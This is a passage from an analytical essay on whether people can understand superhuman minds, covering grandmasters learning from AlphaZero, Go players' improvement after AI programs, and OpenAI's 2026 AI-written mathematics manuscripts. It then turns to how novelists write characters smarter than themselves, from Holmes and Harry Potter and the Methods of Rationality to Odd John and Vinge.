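They began with positions in which AlphaZero had searched several continuations and chosen one. At each step of the chosen line and the rejected ones, they recorded the activity inside its neural network as a list of numbers. They then looked for a concept, represented as another list of numbers, *v*. Multiplying *v* by the network's activity, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They wanted a *v* that scored consistently higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, or consistently lower if the concept was something AlphaZero avoided. Among the lists that qualified, they chose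 one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero and so keeps the concept simple.

Next they discarded concepts that didn't help a second AI system learn to play the relevant positions, and those that already seemed to appear in human games. Then they found positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

In one of these, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found the concept hard to name without oversimplifying it, so the grandmasters had to learn it from examples.

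Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. They first solved some without help. They then studied others along with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the proportion of AlphaZero's moves that each player found:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
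|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit twelve puzzles per stage for the first three players and sixteen for the fourth, which would mean they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, respectively. No comparison group took the tests without the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from noticing that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong. The lessons failed to convey at least one of the concepts.

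Still, after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found moves of the same kind in positions they hadn't seen before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. The study therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman ideas. It can't show that they can learn all of them, because the researchers had already excluded every concept that a second machine couldn't learn. The researchers also taught only grandmasters. A novelist who wanted to use the queen's retreat would need a grandmaster to explain it, and would then have to explain it to readers who may not know the rules of chess.

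### Did Go players understand or copy?

Go offers a much larger test, because thousands of players have spent years studying with programs that can beat them. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo. He said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing itself, beat that version 89–11, so the version that beat Ke Jie was apparently also far from mastering the game.

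Human players improved nonetheless. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until a free program of the new kind came out in 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. A study by Shin and colleagues makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

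But players can improve by copying moves they don't understand, and they did something similar before strong programs existed. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a particular eighth move, which had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that professionals soon stopped playing it. Some may have worked out what was wrong with it, but others probably took his word.

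Copying seems to explain part of what happened after 2017 too. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would have a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. The paper also describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the move that a strong program would. Shin and colleagues also found that players' decisions improved as their moves became more novel, and took this as a sign that the programs had made people more inventive. That may be so, but a move that is new to human play can still be copied from a program.

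Researchers have also replayed three centuries of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's moves matched the human players' moves more often in more recent games. People had been slowly moving towards the program's way of playing long before it existed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its thinking was alien to them.

Beheim reached a similar conclusion from 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024. The arrival of superhuman programs changed people's openings only modestly and briefly. But he mostly measured the first couple of moves, and programs' ideas could completely change the middle of a game without affecting those measures. The studies also don't explain why the improvement levelled off at two points. Players may have taken in everything they could understand, or only what they had time to learn.

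### Producing, verifying and following a proof

Board games have fixed rules and end in a win, a loss or a draw, so people can usually tell whether a strange idea worked. Mathematics is a harder test. Understanding a result involves several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Somebody can *produce* a proof, *verify* that it is correct, or *follow* it, which means seeing why the result is true. Following a proof is usually much easier than producing it, as with Gauss's sum, and a computer can now verify a proof for a person who doesn't follow it.

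On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The French Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that the collection dealt with sixteen problems he had worked on for years. He wept so loudly that he woke his daughter, e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* (2026) reports.

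About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For now, people have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. If experts could find a wrong sign, they could follow at least that part of the argument.

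Using Lean still requires human judgement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, the computer will check a proof of a different problem. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI's earlier solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, had a different kind of mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who spent months on the paper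 would therefore be studying a different proof from the one the computer verified.

Even a perfect match would not be enough for Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, to count himself as *knowing* that a result is true. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. To know a result, he has to study it and convince himself.

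Some of the mathematics produced by AI companies has proved difficult to understand. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised how the AI companies had handled their results. Hindustan Times describes the companies' papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

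This may be because many of the papers are badly written, not because we are in the goldfish's situation. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. People had already edited one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read, which would not help if we were incapable of understanding the ideas.

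Length is another obstacle. OpenAI's claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists is examining it before anyone else may see it. A reader who managed a page an hour in a forty-hour week would need more than six months. Deutsch would call this a shortage of time rather than a limit on understanding, and so far nothing about the manuscripts contradicts him. But mathematicians have had them for only weeks. McGinn's view would gain support if specialists studied good expositions for many years and still couldn't see why a verified proof worked.

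Unlike the goldfish, mathematicians also understand most of the questions. People had worked on many of these problems for years before a machine solved them. Some mathematicians suspect that the model thought up some of the others itself. Those problems are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that these mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have posed them.

The manuscripts carry an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so a novelist could print one of the verified proofs as the work of a fictional genius. The full reasoning would be on the page, and it might well surpass anything a human mathematician has done. But a reader who couldn't follow it would learn only that the character had proved something difficult, and the novelist could have told them that in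 a sentence without including the proof.

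## How do authors write characters who outdo them?

Most authors want readers to follow a fictional genius's thinking, and try to make it better than their own everyday thinking. They have several advantages over their characters. A character has to respond on the spot and gets one attempt, but the author decides what happens and can spend months on the response, ask an expert, and rewrite it.

### Months of work for seconds of thought

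Larry Niven remarked that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. For example, if an author spends 90 eight-hour days, or 2,592,000 seconds, on a deduction that a detective makes in three seconds, the detective thinks 864,000 times as fast as the author.

Most authors use a smaller speed-up than that. In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the writing podcast Writing Excuses, the novelist Dan Wells describes a scene from his book *Bluescreen*, in which everyone has a computer in their head. His heroine, a hacker, is caught between two gangs shooting at each other, and Wells didn't want her to solve the problem by picking up a gun. He took a few days to realise that she could blind the gunmen by filling their vision with pop-up advertisements, but she thinks of it in seconds.

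Her trick would be just as clever if she had also needed a few days. An author can make the detective faster by changing "three seconds" to "one second", but that doesn't improve the deduction. If the author hasn't thought of something by the ninetieth day, the detective won't think of it either.

Extra time can improve an author's ideas, up to a point. The podcast's hosts set their listeners an exercise in which they write down the first solution they think of to a character's problem, spend a week thinking and reading about it, and then compare all their solutions. The author only has to print the best one. An author who has one really good idea a month will have about four in 90 working days, and can give all four to a character in one evening. The character will then seem to think that well all the time, which the author could never do. But Yudkowsky says in Gretta's interview *HPMOR*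 (2025) that thinking the same thoughts for longer won't necessarily take you anywhere new.

### Starting from the answer

An author with a pencil can multiply 8,191 by 131,071 in a few minutes and get 1,073,602,561. The author can then write a scene in which the heroine glances at that number on a blackboard and names the two factors.

Finding the factors without already knowing them is much harder. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn until one goes in exactly. Since 8,191 is the 1,028th prime, this means 1,027 failures before the first success, or about 17 hours at a minute per division. The author avoided this work by choosing the factors first and multiplying them.

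But multiplying the numbers doesn't tell the author how anyone could have found the factors. If another character asks the heroine how she did it, she can only say that she saw it. An author who knows some algebra can give her a better answer. She might remember that 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824 and notice that the number on the board is 139,263 smaller. That difference is 2¹⁷ + 2¹³ − 1, so the number on the board is

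2³⁰ − 2¹⁷ − 2¹³ + 1 = (2¹⁷ − 1)(2¹³ − 1) = 131,071 × 8,191.

Somebody who knew the powers of two by heart could do this quickly, and a patient reader can check it. The heroine now has an idea as well as an answer, but the author had to find the idea or learn it from somebody. Working backwards supplied only her foresight, because the author knew what would be on the blackboard.

The same trick works for plots. *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?*, a question on a writers' forum, includes one contributor's advice to invent a problem that fits a solution you already have. His example is a Chinese phrase meaning "I'm going to hit you with this giant phone", which he supposes sounds much like a polite thank-you to a visitor. A criminal could use it to threaten one person without another listener suspecting anything. The author starts with the fact and invents a character who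 needs it, but to the reader, the criminal seems to have searched everything he knows and found the one fact that could help him.

Another contributor recommends plotting the crime first, in its simplest form, and then replacing each plain clue with an ambiguous or misleading one. The detective's brilliant reconstruction is the author's work in reverse. The contributor compares this to how teachers write algebra exercises, starting with the answer, say 2, and adding complications that cancel out until the equation looks frightening.

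In *Edgar Allan Poe to Phillip P. Cooke*, a letter of 9 August 1846, Poe asked what was ingenious about unravelling a web that he had woven himself for that purpose. He said that readers of "The Murders in the Rue Morgue" confused the ingenuity of Dupin, his detective, with the writer's. He thought the stories were ingenious, but less so than people supposed. He was perhaps too modest, since inventing a good false trail takes some thought, though of a different kind from following one.

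### Yudkowsky's three devices

Yudkowsky describes three ways of getting round Vinge's Law in his guide to intelligent characters (2014).

- The author can plant useful things in earlier chapters. The character has to improvise with whatever is lying around, and the author has decided what is lying around. Wells had already written about intrusive advertisements before his heroine needed them.
- The author can choose only problems that the character can solve, although the character seems to be coping with whatever the world throws at her.
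- The author can declare that a plan works. Many plans that sound excellent fail in real life, but a fictional plan fails only if the author wants it to.

The second device is more powerful than it looks, because readers treat the problems in a story as a fair sample. If a quiz draws on a thousand questions and the author can answer fifty, the author would get about one right in every two rounds of ten random questions. In a novel, the author can pick all ten from those fifty and have the heroine answer them all. A reader who thinks the questions came up by chance will conclude that she knows nearly all thousand answers, as would be reasonable with a real contestant.

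An author can also make every step of a character's plan succeed, even if the whole plan would be unlikely to work. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about an 11 per cent chance. A character whose ten-step plans always work seems to have foreseen every difficulty because the author left the difficulties out.

These devices can make a character more intelligent than the author's effort would suggest, but Yudkowsky warns, "You cannot get something for nothing." He thinks Hollywood's geniuses are unconvincing because their writers try to portray genius without doing any thinking. Not every author plans so deliberately. According to a comment on katydee's post about the guide, Wildbow, who wrote the web serial *Worm*, looked at the guide and replied that he just did what felt natural.

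### Borrowing and rewriting

Research and expert help give authors ideas they lacked. Susan Elia MacNeal knew nothing about code-breaking when she began her novels about Maggie Hope, a mathematician who becomes a British spy, so she asked her friends at MIT. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the podcast's hosts, sometimes leaves blanks in her manuscript for an expert to fill in. She says this makes the character literally smarter than she is.

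Kowal has dyscalculia, which makes arithmetic extremely difficult for her, but Elma, the heroine of *The Calculating Stars*, does calculations for a space programme. So for most of the book Kowal treats mathematics like a magic system. She asserts Elma's intelligence by having other characters keep remarking that nobody is faster at it, and she shows a few results, which Elma simply announces.

Readers who have heard a lot about a character's talent want to see it at least once. Wells compares this to a horror film revealing its monster, which is a let-down if the monster isn't frightening enough. At a congressional hearing, Kowal has Elma explain a formula taken from a book about Mars by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Elma gets through perhaps a sixteenth of it. Her audience is capable but can't keep up, so even readers who can't follow her can see how far ahead of other clever people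 she is.

Revision also helps. When Kowal doesn't know how a character will get out of a room, she works it out on the page in the character's voice: killer bees behind one door, somebody with a drill behind another, and a balcony with a hang-glider behind a third. Wells writes scenes like this too, and tidies them afterwards. Kowal sometimes removes a few steps so that the character reaches the answer just before the reader does. Later in the book, once she has shown that the character can think, she skips all the steps and lets readers assume them.

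The author cuts mostly the character's failures. A real person solving a hard problem has many bad ideas, goes back to some of them, and forgets why they were bad. Readers of the final draft see only the mistakes that make the character look thorough.

### The knees in "The Red-Headed League"

Sherlock Holmes has most of these advantages, though Arthur Conan Doyle did not always make him think fast. In "Silver Blaze", from *The Memoirs of Sherlock Holmes*, Holmes spends a whole day pacing and smoking while he thinks about a case he has read about in the newspapers.

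"The Red-Headed League" contains one of Sherlock Holmes's best pieces of reasoning. Jabez Wilson, a red-haired pawnbroker, is shown an advertisement by his shop assistant for a league for red-headed men. The league pays him four pounds a week to copy out the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in an office across town, until one morning he reads on the door that the league no longer exists. The assistant accepted half the usual wages and spends a lot of time in the cellar, supposedly developing photographs.

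Holmes smokes three pipes, goes to the shop, thumps the pavement with his stick and asks the assistant the way to the Strand. He tells Watson he wanted to see the knees of the assistant's trousers. Then he walks round the corner and finds a bank. That night he waits in the bank's vault and catches the assistant coming up through the floor.

His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody needs a handwritten copy of the encyclopaedia, so the league was paying Wilson to stay out of his shop.
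2. The shop contains nothing worth that expense, and the assistant is always in the cellar, so he is doing something there that takes several hours a day for weeks.
3. The likeliest thing is a tunnel to another building, and a man who has been digging one will have worn and dirty knees.
4. The building behind the shop is a bank.

This is good reasoning, and readers have nearly all the clues before Holmes explains them. Wells says that working out what the dirty knees mean makes readers feel clever, so they think Holmes is clever too. But The NESS's *Spock vs Holmes* (2021) points out that Holmes's "deductions" are mostly inferences to the most likely answer. His conclusion could be wrong even if every clue were accurate. The assistant could have been forging coins in the cellar, which would also take hours and need privacy, and he could have dirtied his knees laying the fires.

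Doyle had settled all of this beforehand. He put a bank behind the shop and had the assistant answer the door in the trousers he wore to dig the tunnel. He also had the thieves close the league when the tunnel was ready, so that Holmes could work out when they would rob the bank. A real detective with the same evidence would have had a good theory, but might have waited in the vault all night for nothing.

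The one really original idea in Doyle's "The Red-Headed League" is to get a man out of his shop by paying him to do something pointless. Doyle had to think of it only once to make both the thief who invents the scheme and the detective who sees through it look clever.

Holmes does surpass Doyle in scepticism, which the NESS calls a great irony. Doyle believed in spiritualism and accepted the Cottingley photographs, in which two girls appeared to have met fairies. He knew that one should not theorise before one has data, because he gave Holmes the line, but he didn't apply it to things he badly wanted to believe. Holmes is a more reliable thinker using only principles Doyle knew, because an author can have a character follow good advice every time, which few people manage in their own lives.

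### Harry Potter's final exam

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments, retells J. K. Rowling's books with a Harry who tries to understand magic scientifically. At the end of chapter 113, published in late February 2015, Harry stands in a graveyard, naked and holding only his wand. The villain Voldemort and 36 of his followers, the Death Eaters, are about to kill him. Yudkowsky told readers that this was their final exam. They had 60 hours to find a way for Harry to escape immediate death, or the story would have a shorter and sadder ending.

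He set strict conditions:

- Harry must save himself, because nobody knows he needs help.
- He can use only abilities that the story has already given him.
- Nothing he says can change what Voldemort wants.
- If he raises his wand, or speaks in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, the Death Eaters will fire at once.
- Nobody can lie in Parseltongue.

Yudkowsky said that Harry could now reach his full potential as a reasoner. Since nobody can know exactly what a smarter mind would do, this meant that Harry could think of anything that a reader could tell Yudkowsky exactly how to do. A reader who suggested that Harry talk Voldemort into releasing him also had to work out how, and could not just assert that Harry was clever enough to find a way.

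Readers sent in a huge number of answers. One reported thinking of two kinds of solution within a minute. Another objected to Yudkowsky's request that people work alone, arguing that two mathematicians together are smarter than the better of the two. The story went on to chapter 122, so on Yudkowsky's terms somebody had found a viable escape. Harry had about a minute to find his, while a reader who used all 60 hours had 3,600 times as long.

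In Yudkowsky's own solution, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while he uses Transfiguration, the magic of turning one thing into another, which needs no spoken words. The wand has to touch whatever it transforms, and it can't transform air. But Harry has secretly learned to transform part of an object, so he starts with a speck of wood at the end of the wand. He stretches it into a thread of spider silk almost too fine to see and guides it round the neck of every Death Eater. He then turns the silk into carbon nanotubes, which are stronger and sharper than steel wire. He loops two more threads, made as nanotubes from the start, round Voldemort's wrists and pulls the whole web tight, killing the Death Eaters and cutting off Voldemort's hands. Harry then knocks Voldemort out with a stunning spell that changes direction in mid-air.

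Yudkowsky uses all three of his devices here. A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015) admired him for preparing the beheadings as early as chapters 7 and 10, where Harry thinks about guillotining his political enemies. Another doubted that anyone could loop a thread round somebody's neck from several metres away without a breath of wind spoiling it, let alone do so perfectly for every Death Eater on the first try. Including two wrists, there were 38 loops, and Yudkowsky declared that they all worked. Even if each had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of all 38 succeeding would be about 14 per cent.

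He also chose a problem that Harry could solve, and some readers thought this made the villain less convincing. Voldemort had been extraordinarily careful for most of the book, yet he let a dangerous prisoner keep his wand. One reader said Voldemort could have taken a dozen simpler or better precautions. Others replied that he had made serious mistakes before. If the complaint is right, Harry seems intelligent partly because Voldemort acts less intelligently than he should.

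The most common objection concerned the rules of magic. One reader accepted that the wand could transform its own tip but thought the story should have established this beforehand. Chapter 91 had hinted at it when Harry noticed that his wand was slightly worn and still worked, but a wand might have been unable to act on itself, just as a gun can't shoot itself. The reader suggested having Harry varnish the wand in chapter 91, so that he could transform the varnish later. This would have been an easy change before publication in an ordinary novel, but Yudkowsky had already published chapter 91.

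In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the hostile critic su3su2u1 made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's solution and the readers', and cited the fantasy author Brandon Sanderson's rule that a writer may solve problems with magic only as far as readers understand it. Niven had faced this difficulty in his science fiction mysteries. In an afterword quoted in *larry niven on science fiction mysteries* (Kirtley, 2009), he asked how readers can anticipate the author when all the rules are strange and they can't even rule out time travel. He thought a writer could give them a fair puzzle, but only "with great difficulty".

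Authors have trouble judging whether they have written a character who outdoes them, because they already know the answer. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he once decided against having Harry's friend Hermione die on Good Friday, before her resurrection, because it seemed too obvious. He now thinks he vastly overestimated how clear his hints were.

### Can readers tell how clever a character is?

In 1938 Yasunari Kawabata reported for a newspaper on a Go match between an old champion and a younger challenger. He later turned it into a novel, *The Master of Go*. The moves in the book are the ones two of the best players in Japan actually made, so Kawabata didn't need to be able to play at that level himself. A strong player can study the moves and judge the loser's decisive mistake.

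Iain M. Banks took the opposite approach in *The Player of Games* (1988). His hero, Gurgeh, travels to an empire where people compete for the throne by playing a game called Azad. Banks describes the enormous boards and the mood of each match but never fully explains the rules. Readers can't judge Gurgeh's moves for themselves, so Banks can make him as brilliant as he likes.

Some readers hate this. One called it a cop-out that ruins any book, but exempted Kawabata because his match was real. Another replied that it matters only if the story is about the game. This seems right for Banks, who is at least as interested in what Azad reveals about the empire as in the game itself. But the novel doesn't show what makes Gurgeh a great player.

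Even when an author writes out a character's thinking, readers differ in how well they can judge it. In an early chapter of Yudkowsky's story, Harry sees a teacher turn into a cat and protests, in a burst of quantum mechanics jargon, that she has violated conservation of energy. A reader who knows no physics may be impressed, but the reviewer su3su2u1, who used to teach undergraduates, found the speech unreadable and the physics wrong.

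In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky writes, "It's hard to distinguish the grades above your own." He had met a man who assumed that a master's degree in chemistry must qualify someone for the hardest problems in artificial intelligence. If every professor seems brilliant to you, he argues, you won't notice the difference between a good one and a great one. This can help novelists, because a character slightly cleverer than the reader may seem just as impressive as one who is far cleverer.

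Readers are better at checking a character's results than the reasoning behind them. When Spock, the famously logical officer in *Star Trek*, announces that the odds are hopeless, the crew nearly always survives. According to The NESS, the writer Julia Galef reviewed his predictions and found that the more confident he was, the less likely he was to be right. Anyone who watches enough episodes can notice this without being able to do his calculations.

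### What makes a speaker or a writer seem intelligent?

Psychologists have studied how people form such impressions of lecturers and authors. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They gave him an impressive introduction and coached him to give a warm, lively lecture on game theory and medical education, full of jokes, invented words and contradictions. Eleven mental health professionals heard him in person. Another eleven watched a recording, as did 33 educators and administrators. All three groups gave more favourable than unfavourable answers on an eight-question form, and nobody identified him as a fake.

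The experiment had no comparison lecture with sensible content, and the form didn't ask directly whether people had learned anything. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated it with the original recording in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014) and added that question. Their students also liked the lecture but didn't believe they had learned much from it. It seems people can enjoy a confident speaker without being completely fooled.

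In one of the five experiments in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer took six application essays for a graduate course in English literature and made two harder versions of each by replacing words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. He asked 71 Stanford students whether they would admit the applicants, on a scale from −7 to +7. The average fell from about 0.7 for the original essays to about −2.1 for those with the most replacements. The students may have been punishing misuse, since a thesaurus often supplies the wrong word. In another experiment, Oppenheimer therefore replaced long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers rated the author of the simpler version as more intelligent.

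These results fit some of the podcast's advice. Amal El-Mohtar, who co-wrote a novella about rival time-travelling spies, worried that she knew too little about spying and compensated by making her spy supremely confident. Dr. Fox did much the same. Oppenheimer's results suggest that giving a genius a larger vocabulary may do more harm than good. But none of these researchers tested fictional characters. Their subjects judged people they believed to be real, after one lecture or a page or two of prose. A novel's reader knows the genius is invented and has several hundred pages in which to start doubting the character's intelligence.

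## How have writers kept the smarter mind out of view?

Readers can't find fault with a character's thinking if the author never shows it. Vinge advised writers to keep their supermen offstage but allowed some exceptions, which Arbital quotes. A story could include a superman who was still a child or in disguise. Vinge also suggested waiting until the superman was senile, an option he said Campbell had never mentioned to him.

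### A child, a disguise and a senile weapon

Vinge's example of the child is *Children of the Atom* (1953) by Wilmar Shiras. It incorporates her story "In Hiding", which appeared in Campbell's magazine *Astounding* (later *Analog*) in November 1948. A psychiatrist, Peter Welles, meets Tim, a thirteen-year-old who works hard to seem like an ordinary schoolboy because he is afraid of what people would do if they knew how intelligent he was. As Welles gains Tim's trust, he learns that the boy breeds cats to study heredity, takes correspondence courses and sells his writing under pen names.

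A gifted adult could do any of this, but it is astonishing in a thirteen-year-old, so Shiras could put Tim decades ahead of his classmates without making him cleverer than she was. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* calls the book surprisingly plausible about how superintelligence might show itself, and praises its treatment of a child whose intellect is more mature than his emotions. The same entry is less favorable to Mark Clifton's "Star, Bright" (1952), in which clever children soon develop what are in effect magical powers. Once the children can work magic, Clifton no longer has to think of clever things for them to do.

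Vinge pointed to Campbell's story "The Idealists" (1954) as an example of the disguise. Rich Horton summarises it in Black Gate's *Super-Intelligent Cats, Shape-Shifting Aliens, and Mysterious Footprints in the Snow* (2017). Human explorers land on a planet with medieval technology, where autocratic dukes forbid scientific experiments. The explorers teach some technology to a clever local man, and the Duke has him killed. They try again with the Duke's son, against the advice of the wisest person on their ship, and the Duke kills him too. Readers watch people of ordinary intelligence blunder for most of the story before learning that a "superwise alien race" has been involved.

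Disguise helps an author because a superhuman pretending to be ordinary has to behave like an ordinary person, which any competent author can write. After the revelation, readers may find a hidden purpose in what they remember. Tim is also in disguise, but Shiras tells readers early and builds the story from what he has been hiding.

Vinge found the senile superman in *Quark*, an American television comedy about a garbage collector in space. He didn't name the episode, but it was probably "May the Source Be with You", first broadcast in February 1978. Green's *Quark (Pilot)* describes the Source as a sentient weapon whose voice only Commander Quark can hear. It promises that his faith in its power will protect him from all harm. His crew scatter or are captured, a laser blast blinds him, and he begins to see why nobody has used the weapon for over 200 years. The enemy commander stops worrying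 when he senses that Quark has the Source with him. TVmaze's *Quark* describes it as "almost all-knowing" but seldom right. The writers could make the Source's past as brilliant as they liked, because they only had to write its bad advice.

### Ending the character early

The most common solution is older than any of these stories and appears in *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (Beresford, 1911), whose genius, Victor Stott, is a boy with an enormous head and an ordinary body. Ted Chiang writes in Lit Hub that the novel is generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence.

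Much of the novel is about cricket. Victor's father, Ginger, is a famous player who wants to teach his son the game and resolves to raise a boy without habits that might get in the way. The narrator, a journalist, comes to believe that habit has held back human evolution, and that Victor is a genius because he was born free of it. The journalist had planned to write Ginger's biography, and the first edition doesn't reach the chapter on Victor's birth until page 65.

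A wealthy landowner, Henry Challis, lets Victor use his large library. He warns the boy that people who can't appreciate his wisdom can still use force against him. Victor ignores the warning and doesn't recognise the danger from Crashaw, a clergyman who thinks him a heretic. Victor dies before he can do much.

Chiang thinks this spared Beresford from having to depict the inconceivable. The word comes from the novel, where Challis's secretary, Lewes, finds it "inconceivable" that such a child could continue to develop. He predicts that Victor will either die young or become commonplace, as he says prodigies do.

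Readers do see how Victor's ideas affect a listener. After a conversation with the boy, Challis is terrified by the thought that knowledge is finite. He argues that people enjoy solving problems, so somebody who knew everything would have no reason to do anything, and perfect knowledge would be like death. Chiang doesn't believe that knowledge will run out, and doubts that any scientist does. But the argument in the book is Challis's, so a reader who finds it weak can suppose that he misunderstood a much better one.

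Later writers also killed their geniuses or took their intelligence away. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931), a scientist, Pollard, puts himself through millions of years of evolution in stages. His mind and body improve at first, but then his brain swells, his body withers, and the final stage turns him into a mass of jelly. In John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, which appeared in a magazine the same year, a radiation accident turns Bork, a surly laboratory technician, into a genius. Both men plan to conquer humanity. Chiang points out that each dies or reverts before he can do so, so neither author had to work out how a superhuman would rule the world.

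### The cat and the king

Olaf Stapledon let his genius live longer. In *Odd John* (1935), a journalist again tells the story of a child of superhuman intelligence, John Wainwright, and mentions Victor Stott as a real person. Chiang is tempted to read the novel as a reply to Beresford, because John avoids Victor's mistakes. John learns to fight after a bully attacks him, and after interviewing an industrialist he decides that getting rich is the best way to become independent.

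These decisions are sensible, but someone of ordinary intelligence could have made them. When John goes beyond that, Stapledon mostly gives only John's conclusions. At the age of five, John gives up mathematics because he has "finished number". The reader sees none of the mathematics and may wonder whether John has really reached the end of a subject in which people still make discoveries, or has just got bored.

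The other superhumans John finds have had little effect on the world because they prefer to stay hidden. Chiang considers this a workable way to portray them, though a less interesting one. John and some of the others eventually start a colony on an island, and when the great powers discover it, the colonists choose to die rather than fight. Kratz (2019), in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, dates the action from 1910 to 1933. John is therefore in his early twenties at most, so Stapledon never had to decide what such a mind would be thinking at fifty.

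The narrator helps to explain why readers see so little of John's thinking. On the first page, he tells John he is going to write his biography, and John laughs at him. The narrator protests that a cat may look at a king. John replies, "Yes, but can it really see the king? Can you, puss, really see me?" In an extract published by epubBooks, the narrator then admits that he has known John since John was a baby and still knows almost nothing of the real one. John later nicknames him "Fido", according to Fantasy Literature.

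An ordinary narrator gives the author an excuse to leave out the smarter character's thoughts. If Stapledon had written the novel from John's point of view, readers would have noticed every missing thought. The narrator is instead a family friend, so readers shouldn't expect him to report thoughts he never heard or couldn't follow. The gaps also make John seem more impressive, since readers tend to assume that whatever baffled the narrator was profound.

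Beresford prepares the same excuse in his opening scene, which also begins the edition he called *The Wonder*. The narrator is on a train, reading the philosopher Henri Bergson, whose conclusion he already accepts but whose reasoning he wants to master. When a woman gets in with a strange-looking baby, he glances at it, takes it for a freak and goes back to his book. Since he has to work to follow Bergson, he is unlikely to be able to follow Victor.

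Such a narrator is a poor judge of the smarter character. The journalist who calls John superhuman might say the same of an unusually clever and arrogant young man, since both would be much cleverer than he is. Readers have to take his word that John is superhuman unless John does something they can assess for themselves.

### Arriving after everyone has left

Vinge had a different problem, because he expected superhuman minds to take over the future where he wanted to set his stories. He thought the best writers could do was "creep up on the Singularity" and stay at its edge. In an interview on the website of USS Hudson Bay, a Toronto science fiction fan club, he called the singularity a great burden on writers. He said they needed "some sort of gimmick" to write hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect real science, about anything more than fifty years ahead.

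In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are inside bobbles, spheres in which time stops, when the rest of humanity disappears. They come out to find the Earth empty, then use more bobbles to jump some fifty million years into the future. Some suspect that aliens attacked everyone else, while others think that humanity became something greater and left.

Vinge could therefore write a novel about the singularity without describing it. He shows the trend just before it through the characters' technology, which is much better among those who entered their bobbles last. The plot is a murder mystery. Somebody deliberately left a woman outside when the others jumped forward, and she lived out her life alone on the empty planet. The detective, Wil Brierson, is a twenty-first-century policeman with no superhuman abilities, and he has to catch a human murderer.

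### How do the Zones of Thought work?

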